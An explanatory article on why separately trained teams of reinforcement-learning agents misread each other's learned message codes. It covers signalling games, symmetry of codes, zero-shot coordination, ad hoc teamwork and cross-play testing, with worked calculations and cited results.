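# Why separately trained teams of AI agents cannot understand each other's messages

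## How agents learn to send messages, and who counts as a stranger

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. Many such tasks go better if the agents can send each other messages. Engineers have usually decided in advance what the messages mean by writing a specification for every system on the channel to follow. Since 2016, researchers have also let agents develop the meanings during training. The agents learn a code, which consists of a mapping from what a sender knows or intends to the message it sends, together with the receiver's matching interpretation. The code works within the team that learned it, but a person, or an agent from another team that learned the same task just as well, will often misread it.

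### From random messages to a working code

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis modeled how signals with no meaning of their own could acquire one. In his model, a sender sees some state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act, and both get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. Machine-learning researchers mostly use a version known as the referential game, where the receiver's act is to name what the sender saw. The item the sender has to convey is called the intent.

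Suppose there are three intents (a cup, a key and a lamp) and three messages (A, B and C). Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed about the simplest learning rule that could produce a code here: each player picks an option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the rule using urns. The sender has one urn per intent, each starting with one ball for each message. The receiver has one urn per message, each starting with one ball for each intent. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn to choose a message or guess an intent. Both players then return their balls, and if the guess was right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

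Suppose the first intent in a run is the key. The sender draws B and the receiver draws "cup" from its B urn, so the round fails and nothing changes. The second intent is the cup. The sender draws C, the receiver happens to draw "cup" from its C urn, and each adds a ball. The sender will now send C for the cup with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the receiver will read C as the cup with probability 1/2. Averaged over the three intents, the chance of success rises only from 33.3 to 34.3 per cent. For the key and the lamp it falls, because the receiver is now less likely to read C as either of them. But every success makes the same success more likely next time. If later successes all fall on three pairings, C for the cup, A for the key and B for the lamp, a round will succeed 73 per cent of the time once each pairing has ten successes, and 96 per cent of the time once each has a hundred.

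Nothing in the game favoured C for the cup. If an early random draw of A had succeeded, the same two players could have learned another code that works equally well.

The rule does not always produce a perfect code. With two intents and two messages, the players eventually reach one, but Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that in larger games a run can, with positive probability, settle on a defective code instead. In the three-message game, the cup and the key might share one message while the lamp has the other two, and the players would then succeed only two times in three.

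Neural networks can take the place of the urns. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes a game in which two networks see the same two photographs, but only the sender's input identifies the target. The sender picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, points to one of them. Both score 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. The networks share no weights, the symbols start out meaningless, and the score is the only training signal.

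### The general problem

Most of the research on learned messages states its tasks in one mathematical form, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a situation that moves forward in steps. At each step the world is in some state, which no agent need see in full. Each agent receives an observation of its own and picks an action. The joint action of all the agents then determines, perhaps with some chance involved, the next state and a single reward that goes to the whole team. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from everything it has itself observed and done so far. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward:

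$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is what both agents do at that step, $R$ is the shared reward and $T$ is the last step. In the referential game, the state is the intent, which only the sender observes. The sender's action is a message, and the receiver's action is a guess made after observing that message. $J$ is then the chance of success, which rose from 0.33 to 0.96 in the run above.

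Because the agents share a reward, none can gain by deceiving another, so when two of them fail to understand each other, the cause is never a conflict of interest. Messages are useful only because each agent sees just part of the state. A receiver that could see the cup would not need a message about it.

Agents usually send messages over a channel where sending carries no penalty and does not directly affect the task. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) set this up in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by giving each agent two kinds of action, those that change the environment and those that other agents only observe. A message can then earn reward only through what the receiver does with it, which makes codes hard to discover. A sender may try a useful message, but if the receiver has not yet learned to act on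 it, no reward follows and the sender becomes less likely to send that message again. Sending and reading therefore have to improve together. A pair can even get stuck with no code at all, with the sender emitting noise and the receiver ignoring it, because neither can do better by changing alone.

A message can be discrete, meaning a choice from a finite list such as A, B and C, or continuous, meaning a list of real numbers. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) used continuous messages in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, and *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes them as the typical choice in later work too. Continuous messages suit neural networks, which learn by following gradients (calculations of how a small change in each number would change the error). A discrete message interrupts this calculation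 because a choice between A and B can't change by a small amount.

Foerster and colleagues describe two methods for learning to send messages. The simpler one treats a message like any other action, and agents learn by trial and error which messages lead to reward. The other, differentiable inter-agent learning, connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. The sender emits a real number, with some noise added, and the receiver's error passes back through the connection to show how the number should have differed. After training, the connection is removed and the system rounds each number to 0 or 1.

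This arrangement is an instance of centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including what no single agent will have later. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a common, milder version, in which each agent acts on its own observations and incoming messages, while the part of the system that estimates future reward uses every agent's observations. After training, each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives. This division suits, for example, robots that learn in a simulator and then work in a building. It also means that every correction a sender receives comes from one particular set of partners and fits its messages to the way those partners happen to interpret them.

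The two papers of May 2016, by Foerster and colleagues and by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, opened the line of research on learned channels in deep reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments had used lookup tables or simulated evolution to learn messages on small predator-and-prey tasks, but most multi-agent work used a protocol fixed in advance. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text, treats the 2016 work as a forerunner. These newer agents start from large pretrained models, whereas the earlier ones used fairly small networks and learned their messages jointly.

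### Self-play and three kinds of stranger

All the training described so far is self-play, in which agents learn with the same partners they will later work with. Often one program controls every player. The algorithm searches for the π₁ and π₂ that together maximize $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where the opponent's origin matters little. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games, where the best π₁ from one run and the best π₂ from another may each work excellently with its own partner but poorly with the other.

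Separately trained agents lack a common convention, a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partners share it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going. A learned code is a convention about messages. A stranger is any partner whose conventions had no chance to form together with the agent's own. Researchers test agents with three kinds of stranger.

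The mildest kind of stranger is an agent from another seed. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run: the starting weights of the networks, the order in which intents come up, and the random choices agents make while exploring. Changing only the seed produces a second team with the same program, task and reward, but a different history of lucky guesses. The test, called cross-play, pairs one member from each of two separately trained teams. It stands in for independent development with every other difference removed, even though a developer could ship both members of one team. If two copies of one program cannot understand each other, there is little reason to expect better of products from two companies.

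An agent built by another method is a more realistic stranger. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in traffic. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on such encounters, mentions robots from different manufacturers in one warehouse. The library includes a set of unfamiliar teammates to test against. Some were trained with various learning algorithms, and others are short hand-written programs. In a game where agents collect food on a grid, for example, one program heads for the food items in a fixed order and another waits for its partner. Agents built by different methods also differ in how well they can adapt. Sriraman and colleagues stress that one partner may follow a single fixed convention while another can switch among several, and that an agent cannot know beforehand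 which kind it has met.

A stranger can also be a person. People have not been trained by an algorithm, and they already have habits and a language, so even a randomly chosen message may seem meaningful to them. They also adapt, unlike a program with a fixed policy. Testing with people is expensive, so researchers often train stand-ins on records of human play. *JaxAHT* supplies 1,299 such records from 180 participants for the food-collecting game.

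### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research fields study agents partnered with strangers. The fields differ in what partners may agree on before they meet and what they may do afterwards.

In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues framed it in 2020, the developers of the two agents are allowed to agree on a learning method, but not on the resulting policies or on labels for the task's states and actions. Each developer trains an agent alone to prepare for a single meeting with the other. The agents have no time to learn further when they meet, so each plays the policy it brought. In the three-message game, the developers could agree on a training procedure, but not on using C to mean the cup.

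If two developers run identical programs with identical seeds on identical descriptions of the task, their agents learn identical codes without solving the problem of communicating with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed that a shared "learning method" may include only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or program code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

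Ad hoc teamwork is the older field. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and to the formal definition that Stone and colleagues gave in 2010. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) reduce it to three assumptions. The newcomer has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates in advance; it cannot change their policies or the way they communicate; and all of them share a common objective, though some may also have aims of their own that do not conflict with it. Nobody has agreed on a method, and the teammates need not have prepared for strangers at all, but the newcomer may adapt during play. In the three-message game with an unknown sender, it could guess what C means, see whether the guess scored, and work out the other team's code over a number of rounds. It does not get a practice session before play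 counts. A variant called few-shot teamwork does allow one, as *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) explains.

A zero-shot policy gets no further training with its new partner, but it can still adapt to what has happened earlier in the same game. Treutlein and colleagues note that good zero-shot policies often establish a convention during play.

Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent has the same reward, while Hu and colleagues present it as a separate problem. Hu's separation is more useful for messages because the two problems differ in how much of the conversation a designer can change. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer cannot change the stranger's code, however arbitrary, so the newcomer has to cope with it. In zero-shot coordination, developers can redesign both ends, so they can look for a training method that never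 produces arbitrary codes.

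## Why a learned code is arbitrary

The urn players ended up with C for the cup, A for the key and B for the lamp. If the sender and receiver both swapped A and C, they would earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either code.

### Relabelling the messages

Write $\sigma(g)$ for the message that a sender uses for intent $g$, and $\rho(m)$ for the intent that a receiver names on getting message $m$. A relabelling $\phi$ shuffles the messages. If the sender applies it to whatever it was going to send, and the receiver undoes it before reading, the receiver names

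$$\rho\big(\phi^{-1}(\phi(\sigma(g)))\big)=\rho(\sigma(g)),$$

which is the intent it named before. This works only on a free channel, because if C cost more to send than A, the swap would change the reward. Both partners also have to make the change. If only the sender swaps A and C, it will send A for the cup and the receiver will name the key.

Researchers call a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged a symmetry. Hu and colleagues state that, in any Dec-POMDP, the expected reward stays the same if both agents' policies undergo the same symmetry. The symmetry may relabel ordinary actions, observations or states as well as messages.

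Two codes that earn equal rewards are equally likely only if the learning rule does not favour one of them. The urn rule favours neither, because every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each series of draws that leads to C for the cup therefore has an equally probable counterpart with A and C swapped throughout. The same holds for neural networks if the starting weights for every message come from the same distribution. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) make the general claim that a process that produces one optimal policy in one run will produce each relabelled version with the same probability in other runs. According to the review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), the philosopher Brian Skyrms held that meaning originates when the players break this symmetry by converging on one of several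 possible signalling systems.

The number of possible codes grows quickly. With N intents and M messages, the first intent can take any of M messages, the second any of the M − 1 that remain, and so on, which gives

$$M(M-1)\cdots(M-N+1)=\frac{M!}{(M-N)!}$$

one-to-one codes. Three intents and three messages allow 6, three intents and five messages allow 60, and five intents and ten messages allow 30,240. These counts leave out codes with synonyms, which work just as well. If all five messages carry a meaning, for example, a receiver can divide them among three intents in 150 ways.

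### What two strangers understand

Take a sender from one team and a receiver from another, and suppose that each team drew its one-to-one code independently, with every code equally likely. The sender wants to convey the cup and sends some message m. The receiver's own team uses m for the cup with probability 1/M, since the cup's message is equally likely to be any of the M. With probability 1 − N/M, the receiver's team never used m at all, and the receiver guesses, with a 1/N chance of being right. Its total chance of naming the cup is

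$$\frac{1}{M}+\Big(1-\frac{N}{M}\Big)\frac{1}{N}=\frac{1}{N}.$$

Accuracy is the same for the other intents, so the average is 1/N. A receiver that ignored the message and guessed would do equally well.

The average hides large differences between pairs. With two intents and two messages, the game that Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed in *Learning to signal*, there are only two perfect codes, so two strangers understand either everything or nothing. With three of each, a sender that uses A for the key, B for the lamp and C for the cup can meet six kinds of receiver:

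| Receiver reads A as | B as | C as | Intents understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | lamp | cup | all three |
| key | cup | lamp | key |
| cup | lamp | key | lamp |
| lamp | key | cup | cup |
| cup | key | lamp | none |
| lamp | cup | key | none |

One pair in six reads all three messages correctly, half the pairs read one correctly, and a third read none correctly. The mean fraction read correctly is 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. No pair reads exactly two correctly, because once two messages are matched to the right intents, the only intent left for the third message is the right one.

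Full agreement becomes very unlikely as codes get larger. Two teams with ten intents and ten messages have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of sharing a code. On average they will agree on one intent, since each has a 1/10 chance of matching, and about 37 per cent of pairs will agree on none. Cope (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, therefore expects no effective cooperation between such teams unless they happen to have learned the same code.

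Defective codes do not change the average score between separately trained agents. Whatever code a receiver has learned, its probabilities of naming the cup, the key and the lamp add up to one for each message. A stranger's message is in effect a random pick from the receiver's messages, so with three equally likely intents, the receiver is still right a third of the time on average.

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, ran a small experiment that allows a rough check of the calculation. They trained five pairs of agents separately on a game with five intents and ten messages. When messages carried no penalty, partners that had trained together scored 0.97, while strangers from different pairs scored 0.15 ± 0.12, near the calculated 0.20. The intents were not equally common, and a receiver that ignored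 every message and always named the most common intent would have scored 0.44. Unequal frequencies distinguish the intents, but they don't distinguish one unpenalized message from another. A better training method also cannot make a single unpenalized message understandable between strangers who share no labels. Agents that Bullard, Kiela and colleagues trained specifically to meet strangers still scored 0.20 with five equally likely intents.

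### When a misread message is worse than silence

In the referential game, a wrong answer costs no more than a missing one. Suppose instead that the receiver is a robot that fetches the object it thinks the sender wants, and that the team gets +1 for the right object, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the robot stays where it is. Partners that trained together earn +1 every time. Two strangers with three intents and three messages are right a third of the time and wrong two thirds of the time, so they average

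$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1)+\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

They would do better with the channel switched off and the robot standing still. The average with N intents is 2/N − 1, which is zero for two intents and −0.8 for ten.

The robot cannot tell that it is misreading the stranger, because the stranger sends only messages that the robot's team also used. A larger vocabulary would help a little. With five messages for three intents, two fifths of a stranger's messages will be new to the robot, and a robot that ignores them will lose an average of 0.2 instead of 0.33. But a network that has learned only to pick an object will pick one for any message, so the designer would have to add an option to do nothing.

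Hu and colleagues found a misreading of this kind in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. They must play cards in the right order, and the team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a card out of order. One trained agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent trained separately by the same method took that hint as an instruction to play its second card, so the hint was riskier than giving none.

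### Continuous messages

A continuous code can vary in even more ways. Let $x$ be a list of numbers that the sender knows, such as an object's position. The simplest sender multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the message $Wx$, and the receiver multiplies the message by a matrix $V$ to recover $x$. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, can undo. If the sender uses $AW$ and the receiver uses $VA^{-1}$, the result is

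$$(VA^{-1})(AW)x=VWx,$$

exactly as before. A receiver from the first team that gets a message from the second team's sender computes $VAWx$ instead, and nothing in either team's training pushed $A$ towards the matrix that changes nothing.

One team might send a position as metres east followed by metres north, while another sends metres north first, then metres east with the sign reversed. Either code gives the exact position to a receiver on the same team. For an object 3 metres east and 1 metre north, the second team's sender transmits (1, −3). The first team's receiver would then look 1 metre east and 3 metres south, about 4.5 metres from the object.

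Physical limits remove some of the freedom in choosing a code. If the channel adds equal noise to every number and caps the size of a message, a code that squeezes its messages together causes more errors, so training will move away from it. But rotating all the messages by the same angle changes neither their size nor the distances between them, and there are infinitely many angles to choose from.

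Neural networks can also apply nonlinear functions. *Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) considers the autoencoder, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the encoder's input. The encoder can apply any invertible function, however convoluted, because the decoder can learn to undo it. Classification is more restrictive. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves for a broad family of models that if two of them learn the same predictions, their internal representations differ only by an invertible matrix. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reaches a similar result for supervised classifiers with enough capacity. A receiver that names an intent is a kind of classifier, so communicating agents may face a similar restriction. Neither paper proves that they do, and the matrix would still be arbitrary if they did.

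The sender's code does not have to match the receiver's exactly. A receiver choosing among three objects in effect divides the space of possible messages into three regions, and any message that lands in the right region will do. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) points out that neural networks tolerate some noise in their input, so an imperfect alignment between two message spaces need not hurt performance on the task. But separate training does not guarantee even a rough alignment. *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) describes a shared language as unlikely without joint training, even when both sides use the same architecture, data and objective.

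### Differences that relabelling does not capture

A dictionary with one entry per message would make two teams compatible if their codes differed only in their labels. It cannot fix some other differences, the first of which is in the facts a code conveys. If one team's messages identify an object and another's give its location, no dictionary can turn the first kind of message into the second. *Semantic Channel Equalizer* (2023) has a milder example with images of handwritten digits. One sender learned to divide its message space into ten regions, one per digit, and another into only two. A receiver that needs to know the digit cannot learn it from a message that only identifies which of two groups the digit belongs to.

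Codes can also differ in when agents send messages, and the timing can even carry the whole meaning. One sender may report an object's position once, on first seeing it, while another repeats it at every step. A receiver used to the repeats may take the first sender's silence to mean that the object has gone.

Ordinary actions can also serve as signals. In Hanabi, a player learns something from which card its partner plays or discards, if it knows the partner's habits. Agents from different teams can therefore misunderstand each other without sending any messages. Hints can also have meanings unrelated to their labels. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change that convention, but a partner that takes colour hints literally will misread it.

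Treutlein and colleagues isolate this problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. Two agents each pull a lever, get +1 if they chose the same one and −1 if they didn't, and then see what the other chose before pulling again. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either convention earns 0.5 per game on average, since half of all first rounds match. If an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, every first-round match leads to a second-round mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. Choosing at random in both rounds would average 0. Renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", so the two conventions differ by more than their labels.

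*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) offers some evidence that these deeper differences matter. It paired agents from different seeds and from different training methods on two grid tasks, and the pairings across methods did particularly badly. If arbitrary labels were the whole problem, agents from different seeds of one method should do as badly together as agents from different methods. But agents trained by different methods also differ in skill and in how they move, which could also explain the gap.

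### What could favour one label

The 1/N result assumes that training favours no label. Treutlein and colleagues formalise this assumption by imagining that each developer receives a copy of the task with its states, actions and observations renamed at random. A learning algorithm then cannot use the names, so any agreement must come from the structure of the task.

Real software may not break ties evenly, even when the seeds differ. Many programs take the first option on a list, so two teams that list the intents and messages in the same order might both tend towards A for the cup. This could inflate the results of tests that pair two runs of one program, so Treutlein and colleagues randomly relabelled their agents' policies before pairing them.

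Developers might also share a less arbitrary preference, such as a bias towards simple rules, which could lead both to choose "repeat" in the lever game. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* describes how agents can reuse signals from one game in another, so two teams with shared earlier experience would not start from meaningless symbols. Messages also stop being interchangeable if some take more effort to send than others and some intents are more common, because the easiest message then suits the most common intent.

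Messages that resemble what they stand for also break the symmetry. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, notes that arbitrary symbols can be shuffled almost freely, and had agents draw instead. The sender saw an image and drew a few straight strokes, and the receiver picked the matching image from ten. In the simplest version, each agent learned alone by playing both roles. These agents understood other agents' drawings of handwritten digits 22.9 per cent of the time and of small colour photographs 15.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Kim attributes this mutual understanding to drawings that look like their targets, though all the agents also used the same network design, which could have made their drawings similar. Most of the code still stayed private, since the agents understood their own drawings of digits about 95 per cent of the time.

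## Cross-play tests and what they show

If two teams' codes differ only in their labels, agents from different teams should score 1/N on average when paired in a referential game. In richer tasks, agents also learn to move, wait and react in ways that suit their own partners, and no such formula predicts how well they will do with an agent from another team. Researchers measure this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separately trained teams.

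### Filling the matrix

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual test for two-player tasks. The experimenter trains S teams with one program and a different seed for each. Every first player then meets every second player for many episodes. The mean score of team i's first player with team j's second player, $J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$, goes into row i, column j of a matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the scores of strangers. The two averages are

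$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2),\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2),$$

and the difference $\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}$ is the cross-play gap.

Take three teams from the three-message game. Team 1 uses A for the key, B for the lamp and C for the cup. Team 2 uses A for the key, B for the cup and C for the lamp. Team 3 uses A for the cup, B for the key and C for the lamp. Their matrix is:

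| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sender 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sender 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Self-play averages 1, cross-play averages 0.22, and the gap is 0.78.

A gap near zero between self-play and cross-play scores can mean either that agents understand strangers perfectly or that they learned nothing and score badly with everyone. Experimenters can rule out the second case by first discarding runs that failed to learn the task. They should judge this by self-play scores alone, because dropping teams that do badly with strangers would remove the problem the test is meant to detect.

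Two partners can score perfectly on the diagonal without sharing one code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes pairs of agents that took turns as sender and receiver. In 40 per cent of the experiments, the two agents earned high rewards while using the signals in exactly opposite ways. One agent might send A for the cup but read A as the key, while its partner sends A for the key and reads A as the cup. Every round between them succeeds, but such pairs could not adapt to a new agent. An experimenter can detect such a pair by having each agent play with a copy of itself.

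The gap also doesn't show whether strangers gain anything from their messages. Testing that requires a comparison with agents that have no messages, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) simulated an aerial observer that sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle that must drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols at each decision. Across 25 seeds and all 600 pairings of strangers, success fell from 98.0 per cent in self-play to 14.4 per cent in cross-play.

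With strangers' messages, the vehicle reached the goal 14.4 per cent of the time. A simple program that Chauhan and Bera wrote to drive to one sector without any message did better, succeeding 24.2 per cent of the time. Teams trained without a channel scored zero, but only because their vehicle learned to stand still, so beating them does not show partial understanding. One possible reason for the strangers' low score is that the symbols carried a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction in which to steer. A vehicle that keeps misreading steering corrections may not reach any sector.

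### Clusters and shared seeds

Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to fall into several clusters, as one would expect if two agents either share a convention or don't. With two intents and two messages, for example, every pair with perfect codes scores either 0 or 1, although the average is 0.5.

Small tests can mislead when training runs cluster around a few codes. If training leads to one of two codes with equal probability, three seeds will all land on the same code a quarter of the time, and the experimenter will report that separately trained agents understand each other perfectly. With eight seeds, the chance of this mistake is 1 in 128. Rare codes are harder to detect. If one turns up in a tenth of all runs, eight seeds will miss it 43 per cent of the time. More seeds cost money, though. Wolski and colleagues trained eight for each version of their program, and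 a single seed took up to nine hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Scores between the extremes often mean that two agents share some habits. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained 30 agents to play Hanabi, ten with each of three methods, and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the agent's usual partner would have made the same move as the new partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this agreement (correlations of 0.87 to 0.91).

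A cross-play matrix also holds less evidence than its size suggests. Chauhan and Bera's 600 pairings come from only 25 training runs, and each run appears in 48 of them. The standard formula for a confidence interval assumes that every score is a fresh draw. To see how far off it can be, suppose that a pair's score is the sum of one contribution from each team, and that these contributions have variance $\sigma^2$. The mean over all pairs then has variance $4\sigma^2/S$. If the experimenter treats the $S(S-1)/2$ pairs as independent, the formula gives

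$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{S(S-1)/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{S(S-1)},$$

which is too small by a factor of S − 1. The interval is then too narrow by the square root of that factor, or 2.6 times for eight seeds and 4.9 times for 25. The error is smaller when arbitrary labels are the only difference between teams, because a team's luck with one stranger is then no guide to its luck with the next. It grows when some teams are better than others with every partner.

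Wolski and colleagues avoid the problem with a method they credit to Forkel and colleagues, in which each seed is paired with only one other seed of the same implementation. They argue that if three of an implementation's eight seeds were weak, pairing every seed with every other would include the weak ones in a disproportionate number of pairings. Weak seeds would appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, but splitting the eight seeds into four random pairs would give the same share on average. The method therefore gives a more reliable interval but doesn't change the expected mean.

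Chauhan and Bera instead keep all the pairings and resample whole seeds. This means drawing 25 seeds at random, allowing repeats, computing the mean cross-play score from their pairings, and repeating the process many times. The spread of the means gives the interval, which is 12.3 to 17.1 per cent for the score of 14.4 per cent.

### Pairing different implementations

Two developers who agree on a learning method will still write different programs, but hardly anyone had tested whether those differences matter. According to Wolski and colleagues, earlier studies of zero-shot coordination almost always trained one implementation with several random seeds, and only a handful also changed the design of the network.

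Their own test extends the matrix. If $\pi_{k,i}$ is the team that implementation k produced from seed i, the score between implementations k and m is the average over all pairs of their seeds, with each team supplying the first player in half the games:

$$\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\frac{1}{2}\Big(J(\pi_{k,i}^1,\pi_{m,j}^2)+J(\pi_{m,j}^1,\pi_{k,i}^2)\Big)$$

The researchers compare the mean of these scores over all pairs of implementations with the mean cross-play score within single implementations. If the mean over pairs is lower, testing with only different random seeds makes agents look more compatible than they are.

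Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play, which trains agents against relabelled partners, in Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi for testing coordination with strangers. They started with three network designs and two strengths of a bonus for varied actions. They then changed details that two programmers might choose differently, such as the starting weights, the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule and the weight given to future rewards. This produced 22 implementations and 176 trained policies. The researchers discarded the half of the implementations that had a mean self-play score below 5. The remaining 11 all used networks with a memory.

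Separately trained agents scored 4.89 on average (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) when paired with agents from the same implementation, and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) when paired with agents from a different one. The difference of 0.04 is negligible, but the first interval is wide enough that the true difference could be about 0.3.

This supports using seeds as an easy substitute for independent programs, but only in a narrow setting. Wolski and colleagues tested one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the result holds for others. One team also made all the variants by changing settings, whereas separate developers working from a written description could interpret it differently or leave out a step that others consider essential. The result may also not carry over to ordinary self-play, because the method was designed to prevent arbitrary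 conventions. Wolski and colleagues cite work in which two training settings meaningfully affected the cross-play scores of ordinary agents.

### Pairing different methods

Agents from different developers may not even share a training method. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* reported an early test of this on learned channels in 2023. It compared four ways of training agents to send messages, where each message was a list of four numbers.

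The paper's own method relies on the idea that agents in the same situation should send similar messages. Each agent collects the messages it has sent and received. For a message m, let H be the other messages from the same episode within a window of five steps, and let K be all other messages in the batch, including those from other episodes. The agent adjusts its messages to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\log\frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k\in K}\exp(m\cdot k/\eta)},$$

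where $m\cdot h$ is large if two messages point in the same direction, and $\eta$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar ones. This pulls messages from the same moment together and pushes the rest apart. The task reward trains the agent's movements but not its messages.

A second method, the autoencoder, trains agents to send messages from which a decoder can reconstruct what the sender saw. A third, positive listening, rewards agents for acting differently when they receive a message than when the channel is blank. The last, differentiable inter-agent learning, passes the receiver's error back to the sender.

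The paper used two grid tasks for cross-play. In Find-Goal, three agents search a 15-by-15 grid for a goal, and each sees only the nine squares around it. An episode lasts at most 512 steps, and shorter is better. In Predator-Prey, four agents that cannot see each other have to surround moving prey on all sides. Each capture earns 10 points, each failed attempt costs 0.5, and each step costs 0.01. The mean results were:

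| Pairing of strangers | Find-Goal (steps) | Predator-Prey (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, two seeds | 468.75 | −17.20 |
| Autoencoder, two seeds | 479.96 | −37.86 |
| Positive listening, two seeds | 492.08 | −27.07 |
| Differentiable, two seeds | 476.07 | −22.85 |
| Contrastive and autoencoder | 471.66 | −28.49 |
| Contrastive and positive listening | 487.56 | −24.61 |
| Contrastive and differentiable | 488.28 | −28.78 |
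| Autoencoder and positive listening | 440.18 | −31.56 |
| Autoencoder and differentiable | 472.85 | −29.73 |
| Positive listening and differentiable | 486.41 | −22.89 |

The paper's table does not support its statement that pairings across methods are particularly bad, a result that would have suggested that methods differ in more than their labels. The best Find-Goal result came from a mixed pairing, the autoencoder with positive listening, though its scores also varied the most. Mixed pairings in Find-Goal averaged 474 steps, against 479 for pairings within a method. In Predator-Prey they averaged −27.7 against −26.2, and the autoencoder agents did better with every other method than with autoencoder agents trained from other seeds.

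Results in Hanabi are equally mixed. Yu and colleagues compared three training methods. Agents trained with one method scored 9.97 out of 25 with partners from the other two methods, but only 7.70 with partners trained with the same method from different random seeds. Agents from the other two methods did better with partners trained with their own method.

In Find-Goal, every pairing of strangers did much worse than teams that had trained together. The strangers' scores were all so close to the 512-step limit that they could barely show differences between kinds of stranger. The paper also reports results for agents trained without messages, which were the slowest of the Find-Goal teams that stayed together. But it does not test mixed teams of no-message agents from different runs, so the cross-play results cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from the messages.

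In Predator-Prey, messages may not have been the main problem. Among teams that had trained together, agents without messages caught both prey in 48 per cent of test runs, compared with 67 per cent for the contrastive agents, 52 for the autoencoder, 50 for positive listening and 33 for differentiable learning. Three of the four methods gained little or nothing from their channel even among partners. With strangers, their teams lost between 23 and 38 points on average, while a team that never attempted a capture would lose only 2 points in a full episode of 200 steps (or 8, if the score adds up the penalties of four agents). The strangers must have made many failed attempts, which could easily come from incompatible ways of hunting.

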